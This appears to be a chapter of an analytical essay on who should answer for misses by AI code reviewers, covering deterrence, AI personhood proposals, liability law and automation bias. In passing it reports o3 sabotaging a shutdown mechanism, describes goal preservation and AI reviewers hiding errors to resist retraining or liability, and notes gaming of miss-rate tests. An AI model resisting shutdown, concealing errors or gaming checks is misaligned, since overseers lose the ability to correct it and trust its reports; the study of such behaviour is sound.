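If a tool is missing, an agent finds another one, and if a machine is slow, it moves the work elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues see a legal penalty as another obstacle of this kind. A competent agent that knows about a penalty will avoid it whenever it would set back the agent's goal, even if the agent isn't conscious and doesn't respect the law. Cranefield and Oren similarly expect a rational software agent to put more resources into goals for which it is accountable.

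*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this picture. It gave models a choice between a guaranteed number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at only about 7.6 guaranteed tokens, so it gave up expected winnings for safety. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as perfect risk neutrality on the paper's scale. An agent that weighs its options this way makes the same calculation as the deterrence condition.

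Not every new model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers depended more on the context. But several of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the choices between lotteries as pure numbers and gave little weight to legal constraints. An agent like that might pay a fine whenever the violation was worth more. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict what agents do in realistic work. The prompt also stated the stakes directly, whereas an error that a reviewer misses may cost someone money eight months after that instance has ended.

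### Thin and thick identity

Even an agent that responds to penalties cannot be deterred if the penalty falls on something else. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that the law would need. *Thin identity* ties each action of an AI system to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick identity* identifies the agents themselves, as lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

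They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will work. The right target depends on whose goals are at stake, which is much harder to tell with AI systems, because seventeen copies of a model working on one job might share a goal or each have its own.

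Whether a threat to later copies could influence an instance depends on the same question. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that this was the only copy and that it would never run again. This suggests that some models distinguish between the end of one run and the end of all of them. It is only weak evidence that a model would review a payment more carefully for the sake of next year's instances, and newer models may behave differently from o3, which dates from 2025.

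### A corporation run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. A secure digital certificate would authorise each of its actions. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

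The A-corp wouldn't need to settle in advance which instances count as the same agent. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore have reason to audit the systems it gives control to, and to choose only those that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to take precautions because paying damages would reduce the resources they need.

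An A-corp is a rather poor fit for a reviewer that a deployer calls for one task. The A-corp would last, but the instance doing the review would end within minutes. A threat to the A-corp's assets would influence the manager, which decides which model does the checking, how long it can spend and how often to test it. At the payments company, people already make those decisions, so an A-corp would put a new legal entity between them and the damage.

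An A-corp would also have little money to pay damages with. If it did all of the payments company's reviews at GitLab's advertised price, it would earn 50,000 dollars a year, while a miss rate of 10% would cause 5 million dollars of damage a year. It would have to charge 25 dollars per review, a hundred times as much, just to cover that damage. At the lower price, the first judgment would take everything it had, so the threat of a second would not deter it.

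The proposal makes more sense for a reviewing service that AI agents run and sell to many firms, with no person making the daily decisions. Victims would then have a named defendant and could find out who owns it. But a reviewer with assets to lose also has a reason to hide its misses. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect people and agents who face liability to try to hide who did what.

### Registering an agent and seizing its software

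Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up, so an AI system could face sanctions without getting a vote. The system would first need an address, meaning a stable way to identify and reach it. This could be an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address, a digital identity that doesn't depend on a central authority.

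They model sanctions on maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody settles the claim, sell it to pay the victims. By analogy, a court could seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

Leibo and colleagues are concerned with long-running agents, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Ship arrest helps when an owner is hard to find, but anyone can find the owner of a reviewer at a payments company. Arresting the reviewer's software would stop further misses, but it wouldn't raise money as selling a ship does. The model weights usually belong to the provider, which may be using them to serve thousands of other customers.

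### Retraining after an error

When a person makes a serious mistake, punishment and learning often come together. Developers can correct a model without punishing it by retraining it on its errors. In reinforcement learning, outputs that score badly lead to changes in the weights that make similar outputs less likely. This works even if the model never expected a penalty, just as selective breeding can produce calmer dogs without deterring any of them.

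Retraining doesn't deter the present version, because it produces a different one. At the payments company it also comes late. A version that serves from January to June approves a defective change in March, and the defect surfaces in November, when the second version is already in service. The first version that could be trained on the miss starts the following January. A deployer can act faster by rewriting the reviewer's instructions or adding a check, and usually has to, because few can retrain a model they rent from a provider.

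Retraining also does not always teach the intended lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, which may teach the puppy that the bedroom is fine. A reviewer that loses reward for its misses might learn to recognise that kind of defect, or to reject more of everything. Developers can only train on misses that someone has found, so approving work with an undiscovered defect counts as a success, and training may reinforce whatever led to the approval.

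The celebrity experiment shows how this could go wrong. Under plain instructions, 98.6% of Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. A developer who rewarded labels that matched the facts would have rewarded nearly all of these, and so taught the model to guess.

Retraining could influence the present version in one way, through what Arbel and colleagues call *goal preservation*. A system with this tendency resists changes to its goals because it foresees that new goals would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Such a reviewer would have a reason to avoid retraining, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because the reviewer could hide its errors instead of making fewer.

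### What memory would add

Statelessness is a design choice. A deployer can store notes on past reviews and give them to each new instance, which would then know which modules had caused trouble and which kinds of defect earlier reviewers had missed. This would be useful even if it deterred nothing, and it works much faster than retraining. An agent would also need at least this kind of memory before a later consequence could affect it.

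But a deployer that gives an AI reviewer memory would lose some advantages of statelessness. Belotti and colleagues point out that separate calls to a model produce independent results with no practice effects or fatigue, so its accuracy stays flat over repeated runs. A deployer can therefore learn something about next week's reviews from a test today, as long as the version and the type of work stay the same. The same test would be less informative for a reviewer whose memory grows every day. A stateless instance also can't remember who brings it business. Gujarat's auditors could win clients by being lenient, but an instance has no next contract to win, although its provider does.

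Memory can also preserve mistakes. *History Anchors* (2026) tested models in 100 scenarios, giving them a record of three harmful steps already taken and asking them to choose the next action. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe action under a neutral prompt. When a single sentence asking for consistency with earlier behaviour was added, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose unsafe actions without the extra sentence in 76% and 48% of scenarios, respectively.

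These were harmful actions rather than bad approvals, but it is ordinary to ask a reviewer to follow precedent, and a few wrong approvals in its memory could then become the precedent. A safer memory would record how each approval turned out, and the deployer would tell the reviewer to learn from those outcomes rather than match its earlier verdicts.

### The jobs that don't need a frightened reviewer

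Removing bad reviewers, one of the five jobs of accountability, is easier in one respect when the reviewer is an AI. A deployer can withdraw a version and stop all its instances at once, whereas a licensing board acts against one inspector at a time. But the replacement may share the same blind spot if it uses a related model.

Buyers can still learn which AI reviewers to trust if someone counts each version's misses and false alarms and publishes the counts. They can use those figures whether or not the reviewer cares about its reputation.

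Teaching the profession may even work better, because new instructions can carry a lesson to every instance. Learning why a particular error happened is harder. Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as a process in which someone gives an account of what they did, answers questions about it, and then faces a judgment. A new instance can produce a fluent account of an approval from last March, but unless someone stored the original reasoning, that account is only a guess at what an earlier instance did.

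In practice, both compensating victims and deterring careless reviews require a firm. A firm has money to compensate victims, is usually still around when a defect surfaces, and can pay for more careful reviews. At the payments company, a second review of every change would pay for itself if it prevented one miss of average cost, which means lowering the miss rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

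## Choosing which firm pays for an AI reviewer's misses

Suppose the payments company's AI reviewer approves a change that charges thousands of customers twice. The payments company, as deployer, chose to let a model approve changes, and the provider built the model. Either firm could therefore pay for the damage, or they could split it by contract. Whichever firm pays has a reason to prevent the next miss, so the choice affects how many misses occur as well as who loses money.

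Managers disagree about who should answer for such errors. Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential mistake. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the tool, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that the senior executives he asked mostly replied that they had never thought about it, according to a Vietnamese newspaper article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*

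The employee, the manager and the risk team all work for the deployer, so roughly three quarters of the respondents agreed on the firm and disagreed only about who within it.

In a survey of 1,001 senior IT managers at large US organisations, three in four expected their own department's leaders to take the blame if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer (Estado de Minas, *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA*, 2026). That was more than twice the share who would blame the supplier. More than a third thought their organisation would try to settle a serious incident quietly. Workato, which paid for the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits from answers that show worry.

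### The argument first made for hospitals

*Enterprise liability* makes the firm pay for harm instead of the individual who erred. In the early 1990s the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for it in medicine. Under their proposal, patients could sue the hospital but no longer the doctor.

They argued that many injuries come from the way a hospital organises its work, as when nobody passes on a test result, and that no single doctor can fix this. A doctor also faces too few claims for anyone to tell carelessness from bad luck, so insurers tend to charge careful and careless doctors in the same specialty similar premiums. A hospital faces enough claims for insurers to base its premium on its record. Finally, a case with one defendant costs less than a case in which the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the hospital each hire a lawyer to blame the others.

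The Clinton administration considered enterprise liability for its health reform in 1993 but backed away after doctors' organisations objected. They disliked the idea partly because a hospital that paid for doctors' mistakes would want to tell them how to practise.

That objection doesn't apply to an AI reviewer, which has no professional independence to protect and no savings for a court to award. The argument about numbers is stronger than it was for hospitals, because a single version of the reviewer checks 100,000 changes in its six months at the payments company.

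The hospital debate left open which enterprise should pay. The Clinton proposal would have put liability on the health plans that paid for care, while Abraham and Weiler preferred the hospital, where the care took place. The choice between an AI reviewer's provider and its deployer is similar.

### Deployer or provider

The first argument for making the deployer pay is that it controls how the reviewer is used. It decides which changes the reviewer may approve alone, how long the reviewer may work on each one, whether anyone checks a sample afterwards, and how quickly a bad change can be undone. A model that is safe in one job can be dangerous in another. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* gives the example of a system that spots discrepancies in invoices well but shouldn't be allowed to change a supplier's payment details. Jerry Caviston, who runs the software firm Archive360,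 told ITPro that the deployer has to answer for how it uses an agent, even if the provider is partly responsible for a defect.

The deployer also sees the defects that surface in its own systems, and it gets most of the profit. If an engineer needed 15 minutes per change at 80 dollars an hour, reviewing the payments company's 200,000 changes by hand would cost 4 million dollars a year. The AI reviewer costs 50,000 dollars, which is all the provider earns, and the company keeps the difference.

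The case for making the provider pay is that only the provider can change the model, and a blind spot in the model affects every customer. Suppose 100 firms like the payments company use the same reviewer, and the provider could lower the miss rate by one percentage point for 5 million dollars. The improvement would save each deployer half a million dollars a year, so none of them would pay for the work alone, but together they would save 50 million a year.

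The provider may also know more about the model's weaknesses than any one deployer, because it tests the model before release and hears complaints from many deployers. And it writes the advertisements that persuade them to trust the reviewer.

A provider might work to reduce misses even without liability, because a reviewer that misses less could sell for a higher price. But few buyers can compare miss rates when they choose a reviewer. Until they can, making the provider liable for some of the loss gives it part of the incentive that a published track record would.

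Splitting the loss by contract is appealing because each firm can prevent misses that the other can't. The two firms also know more about their arrangement than a court or legislature does, and they can set a price for the risk. But when firms split a loss, each gets only part of the benefit of preventing it.

### What a share of the loss buys

Halving the payments company's 10% miss rate would prevent 50 of its 100 misses a year and save 2.5 million dollars. A company that bears the whole loss would spend up to that much a year on better review.

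If the company bears only 40% of the loss, the same improvement is worth only 1 million dollars to it. If better review costs 1.5 million, the company saves money by leaving the miss rate at 10%, and 2.5 million dollars of avoidable damage happens every year.

If the provider bears the other 60%, it would gain 1.5 million dollars from the improvement. Assume that either firm could pay for it:

| Yearly cost of halving the miss rate | Deployer bears all the loss | Deployer bears 40%, provider 60% |
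|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million dollars | Deployer pays | Either firm would pay |
| 1.2 million | Deployer pays | Only the provider would pay |
| 2 million | Deployer pays | Neither would pay alone |
| 3 million | Nobody pays, and nobody should | Nobody pays, and nobody should |

If a better reviewer costs 2 million dollars, the two firms would do better to share the bill, for example with the deployer paying 0.8 million and the provider 1.2 million. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain easily will reach deals like this wherever the law first puts the loss. Two firms with a contract can bargain. But if the other 60% of the loss falls on the payments company's customers, thousands of people with small losses won't get together to buy the company a better reviewer.

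How much of the loss the two firms bear together matters more than how they split it, because a contract can correct a bad split but can't easily correct for a loss that neither firm bears.

### Caution, adoption and the missing standard

Liability for misses encourages a provider to make its reviewer reject more changes. Suppose the provider bears the whole cost of misses and can choose a stricter setting that reduces misses from 100 a year to 90, saving the provider 500,000 dollars. The stricter setting also raises the false alarm rate from 1% of sound changes to 5%, adding 7,960 false alarms. If each wastes 100 dollars of an engineer's time, they cost the payments company 796,000 dollars. The provider would choose this setting even though it leaves the two firms together almost 300,000 dollars worse off.

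A deployer that pays for both misses and false alarms would keep the reviewer's old setting. This is a good reason to leave most of the loss on the deployer when the reviewer checks the deployer's own code. The reason is weaker when the reviewer decides on job applications or insurance claims, because false alarms then harm outsiders too. Making a firm pay only for bad approvals in those cases would push it towards rejecting good applicants.

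Another objection is that liability slows adoption of AI reviewers that are better than people. That depends on whether the law treats AI and human reviewers alike. Suppose customers bear the damage, human reviewers would miss 15% of the defects, and courts make the company pay only for the reviewers' careless misses, which are half of the total. The company would pay 3.75 million dollars a year with human reviewers. If it had to pay for every AI miss, careless or not, it would pay 5 million with the AI reviewer, although the AI reviewer causes 2.5 million dollars less damage.

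The savings on engineers' time would still lead this company to choose the AI reviewer. A firm that reviews a few hundred expensive plans a year saves much less on labour, so the harsher rule could change its decision. Applying the same rule to misses by people and by models removes the problem.

Courts also have no settled standard of care for AI reviewers. An American judge, Learned Hand, suggested in 1947 that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. By that test, a deployer that refused to spend $1.5 million to prevent $2.5 million of expected damage would be careless. But applying the test requires the reviewer's miss rate, which many deployers have never measured. Firms therefore don't know how careful they have to be, and the medical evidence suggests that a clear standard might matter more than the size of the damages.

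Making a firm pay whether or not it was careless avoids this problem. But a similar problem arises under product liability law, because a court must still decide whether a reviewer that misses one defect in ten is itself defective.

### When a firm answers for what acts on its behalf

Employers generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. A model isn't an employee or a legal person, and defendants have tried to use that to avoid liability.

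The best-known attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. He bought it, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow applications after purchase.

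Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In an email discussion, Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), law professor Kelvin Low picked out this reply as a key passage of the decision.

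The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. As Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable steps to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning, that a firm can't treat a model it puts in front of its customers as a separate party, is simple enough to apply to an AI reviewer.

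*Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about AI that screens job applicants, tests whether the provider can be liable as well as the firms that use its AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time, once at 1:30 in the morning. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024, including on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. She rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

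In June 2026 the judge refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, she also let claims under California employment law proceed for applicants and jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. If that holds, a provider could face its home state's law over decisions its customers make elsewhere.

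Workday gave the provider's standard defence in court papers of 10 November 2026, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It said each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. By the time of the filing, more than 15,000 people had joined the age-discrimination part of the case. Workday was asking the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions.

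No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. A win for the plaintiffs would rest on discrimination statutes, which don't apply to a missed bug in a payments system. Mobley is also complaining about what, for an AI reviewer, would be called false alarms. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejected at least knows about the rejection, but the victim of a miss may never learn that a reviewer was involved.

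### Negligence, with and without help for the claimant

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that a firm was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025). The rule applies to both providers and deployers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The technology lobby TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

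The rule doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. A deployer and a provider can therefore each blame the other, and a court can divide the loss between them.

The argument about foreseeability gives deployers a reason not to measure their reviewers' miss rates. A deployer that has measured a miss rate of 10% can hardly claim that a miss was unforeseeable, while one that never measured might try. The rule would work better if courts treated approving 200,000 changes a year with an untested reviewer as careless in itself, but they may not.

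In the EU, each country mostly sets its own negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties behind Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the withdrawal in the European Parliament in October 2026. The Socialists called it a big mistake, and the Greens wanted AI firms to pay for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

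In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says supporters of new rules think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but the fines go to the authorities and don't compensate victims.

Italy has acted on its own with Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, which keeps fault as the basis of liability but helps claimants to prove it. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of system logs, risk documents and information about human oversight. If the opposing party refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the defendant breached the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant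 shows otherwise. Complying with the Act, even with a certificate, doesn't rule out liability. Victims may also sue the liable firm's insurer directly. These details come from an article on the legal site Mondaq.

These tools work for contractual claims too, so a deployer suing its provider should be able to use them. They have two weaknesses. A provider that isn't a party to the case risks a penalty of only 1,500 to 10,000 euros for withholding its records, and it may choose to pay that to keep them secret. And the presumption applies only if there is a breach of the AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028. A reviewer of ordinary code will often fall outside the high-risk classes.

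### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability puts the loss on the manufacturer whether or not it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends it to software, for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), AI providers count as manufacturers and cloud services as products.

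Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though others, such as an insurer that has already paid the victim, can claim in their place. The damage must be one of three kinds:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally

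A victim who suffers one of these can also recover the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages after an injury.

Take a patient in a hospital where an AI reviewer checks scans and clears one with a visible tumour. The patient normally has to prove that the reviewer was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, for instance a specialist's opinion that the tumour was visible on the first scan.
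2. The court then orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the reviewer was defective. It does the same if the reviewer broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
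4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The provider can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also request disclosure of evidence from the patient if it shows a need for that evidence.

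The hardest part is deciding what "defective" means for a reviewer. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court has to consider all the circumstances. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, these include any failure to prevent it. This seems to fit a reviewer of medical scans, so each miss would count against it. But a single miss doesn't prove a defect, and a provider could argue that its reviewer misses fewer tumours than radiologists do. No court has had the chance to decide how much weight that argument deserves.

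The directive puts strict liability mainly on the provider, and extends it to importers and others if the provider is outside the EU. A hospital that only uses the reviewer isn't a manufacturer, but it could become one by building a reviewer for its own use or substantially modifying one it bought. Minor changes to the instructions probably wouldn't count, because a substantial modification generally has to increase the risk and change the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee. A hospital that rewrote a general code reviewer to approve drug doses would be at much greater risk of being treated as a manufacturer.

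The deployer is in a different position if the work under review is itself a product. If a carmaker lets an AI reviewer approve a change to its braking software, people injured by the brakes can claim from the carmaker, as the car's manufacturer, without showing that anyone was careless. Whether a person or a model approved the change doesn't affect their claim.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them, and that firm can then seek a share from the others. None of them can reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a third party or relying on a contract. So a provider that lets customers misuse its reviewer can't pass the risk to the patient by putting a warning in the hospital's contract.

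The UK hasn't changed its law. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products under the strict liability regime. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the Commission expects to report late that year, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### Losses that no rule covers, and what a contract can do

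Most of the damage in the payments example falls outside these rules. Suppose a defective change stops card payments for a day and a restaurant company loses 10,000 dollars in sales. The company can't recover that loss under the EU directive, because it isn't a natural person and lost sales aren't property or data. An individual whom the system charged twice can't recover the loss either, because it is only money. The Legal 500 notes that software sold purely between businesses is largely outside the regime for the same reasons.

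A negligence claim may not help the restaurant much either. Courts in many countries, especially common-law ones, are reluctant to award damages for a purely financial loss unless the defendant had a special responsibility towards the victim. Moffatt won because he had relied on information the airline gave him. The restaurant never relied on anything the reviewer produced, and it has no contract with the provider. It can sue the payments company under their contract, but that contract may limit what it can recover.

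If merchants like this one bear 60% of the loss from each miss, the payments company again bears 40%, and it will turn down any halving of the miss rate that costs more than 1 million dollars. This result comes from the ordinary law of financial loss, not from either firm using the AI to avoid responsibility, and it matters more when a reviewer approves 200,000 changes a year.

A deployer can voluntarily accept more of the loss by promising customers fixed compensation for each failure. The promise gives it a reason to pay for better review and may also attract customers.

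The contract between the deployer and the provider usually determines how they split the cost of misses. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer has paid over some period. If the limit is a year's fees of 50,000 dollars and misses cost the two firms 5 million, the deployer bears at least 99% of that cost. In an IBM survey of more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, only 33% cited legal or contractual terms on AI vendors' liability for agent failures, according to TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*.

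A better contract would have the deployer bear the loss from ordinary misses and the provider pay when the reviewer does worse than promised. The provider might guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% and pay 300,000 dollars, which is 60% of the resulting loss, for each percentage point above that. If the reviewer missed 12%, the provider would owe 600,000 dollars, or twelve years of fees. No provider would accept that at 0.25 dollars a review. But if it saw a one-in-five chance of missing 12%, and otherwise expected to meet the guarantee, it would expect to pay 120,000 dollars a year on average. It could cover that by charging 0.60 dollars more per review, although it would want something extra for taking the risk.

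The deployer would still pay for every miss up to 10% and for 40% of the excess, so it would still have reason to restrict what the reviewer may approve and to check samples of its work. The provider would have reason not to promise a miss rate it can't deliver. Both firms would also have reason to manipulate the measurement, the provider by training its model on the test cases and the deployer by choosing unusually difficult ones. They need to agree in advance who picks the defects, how many to use and what counts as a miss.

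## Deciding whether a person must sign

Liability gives a firm a reason to improve its AI reviewer, but it affects individuals within the firm only indirectly. People therefore often demand that a named, licensed person sign every approval the model makes. At the payments company, an engineer would look at each change the AI reviewer had approved and sign it before it took effect.

### What a signature adds

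Unlike an instance of a model, a professional with a career at stake will normally expect the consequences of signing, care about them, and still be there when they arrive. The professional can also explain months later what they looked at.

Courts and licensing boards can already hold such a person to account, and no court could do anything comparable to an AI model. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the doctor who confirms an AI system's suggestion responsible for the final decision, just as if the doctor had misread a test. In the US, a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool wrote it. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, describes a June 2026 case, *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which a federal appeals court imposed fines of 2,500 dollars each and a six-month suspension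 from practising before it.

A human signer can also refuse. An engineer with a reputation to protect has a reason to tell a manager that a change isn't ready, but a deployer that finds its AI reviewer too strict can quickly rewrite the reviewer's instructions.

### Thirty-six seconds per change

A person who works 250 eight-hour days a year has 7.2 million working seconds, or 36 seconds for each of the payments company's 200,000 changes. Nobody can read a change carefully in that time, even with their career at stake. If a careful reading takes 15 minutes, as assumed earlier, the company needs 25 full-time engineers and is back to spending 4 million dollars a year.

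A person who signs without time to check becomes what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. People blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and whoever designed it.

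One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water in the steam generators, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off the pumps that were still running. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made errors, but managers had also left a filter problem unfixed for weeks, and designers had built a control room that hid the information the operators needed.

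If a change at the payments company charges thousands of customers twice, an investigation will identify the engineer who reviewed it for 36 seconds. Disciplining that engineer won't give the next one more time to review. It may also convince everyone that the company has dealt with the problem, which makes the real causes less likely to change.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the requests, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account.

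A hurried signer can still be worth the money. At 80 dollars an hour, one full-time signer costs 160,000 dollars a year and covers that cost by catching 4 of the AI reviewer's 100 misses. The arrangement does harm when the company treats the signature as a full check, for example by letting the AI reviewer handle riskier changes because "a human approves everything", and blames the signer for the other 96 misses.

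### How often people catch a model's errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Compared with their results when the suggestion was right, the share of mammograms they rated correctly when it was wrong fell sharply:

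| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the best group was wrong in more than half of the cases where it most needed to disagree. The setting was artificial, since no real product was involved, and a signer at the payments company would also face much rarer errors. Only about 1 in 2,000 of the AI reviewer's approvals is a miss, so the signer would see one every two or three working days among hundreds of sound changes. That rarity is unlikely to make errors easier to spot.

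Training in the weaknesses of language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If the whole loss came from those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points.

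Doctors sometimes do better, as in the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, where general cardiologists oversaw a medical model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, caught most of them, and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. But the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it leaves out any fabrications they overlooked.

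The difference may lie in how hard the output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more as independent checking gets harder. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises similar findings that explanations can make people rely on a model too much, and help only when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. People also rely on a model less if they must decide before seeing its recommendation.

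Warning signers about a particular case can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other models rated each answer. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The advantage came from telling them where to look, which takes little of a signer's time.

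None of the written-case experiments put a doctor's licence at risk, so they don't test whether liability makes people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. The nearest real-world evidence comes from lawyers, who are personally responsible for what they sign.

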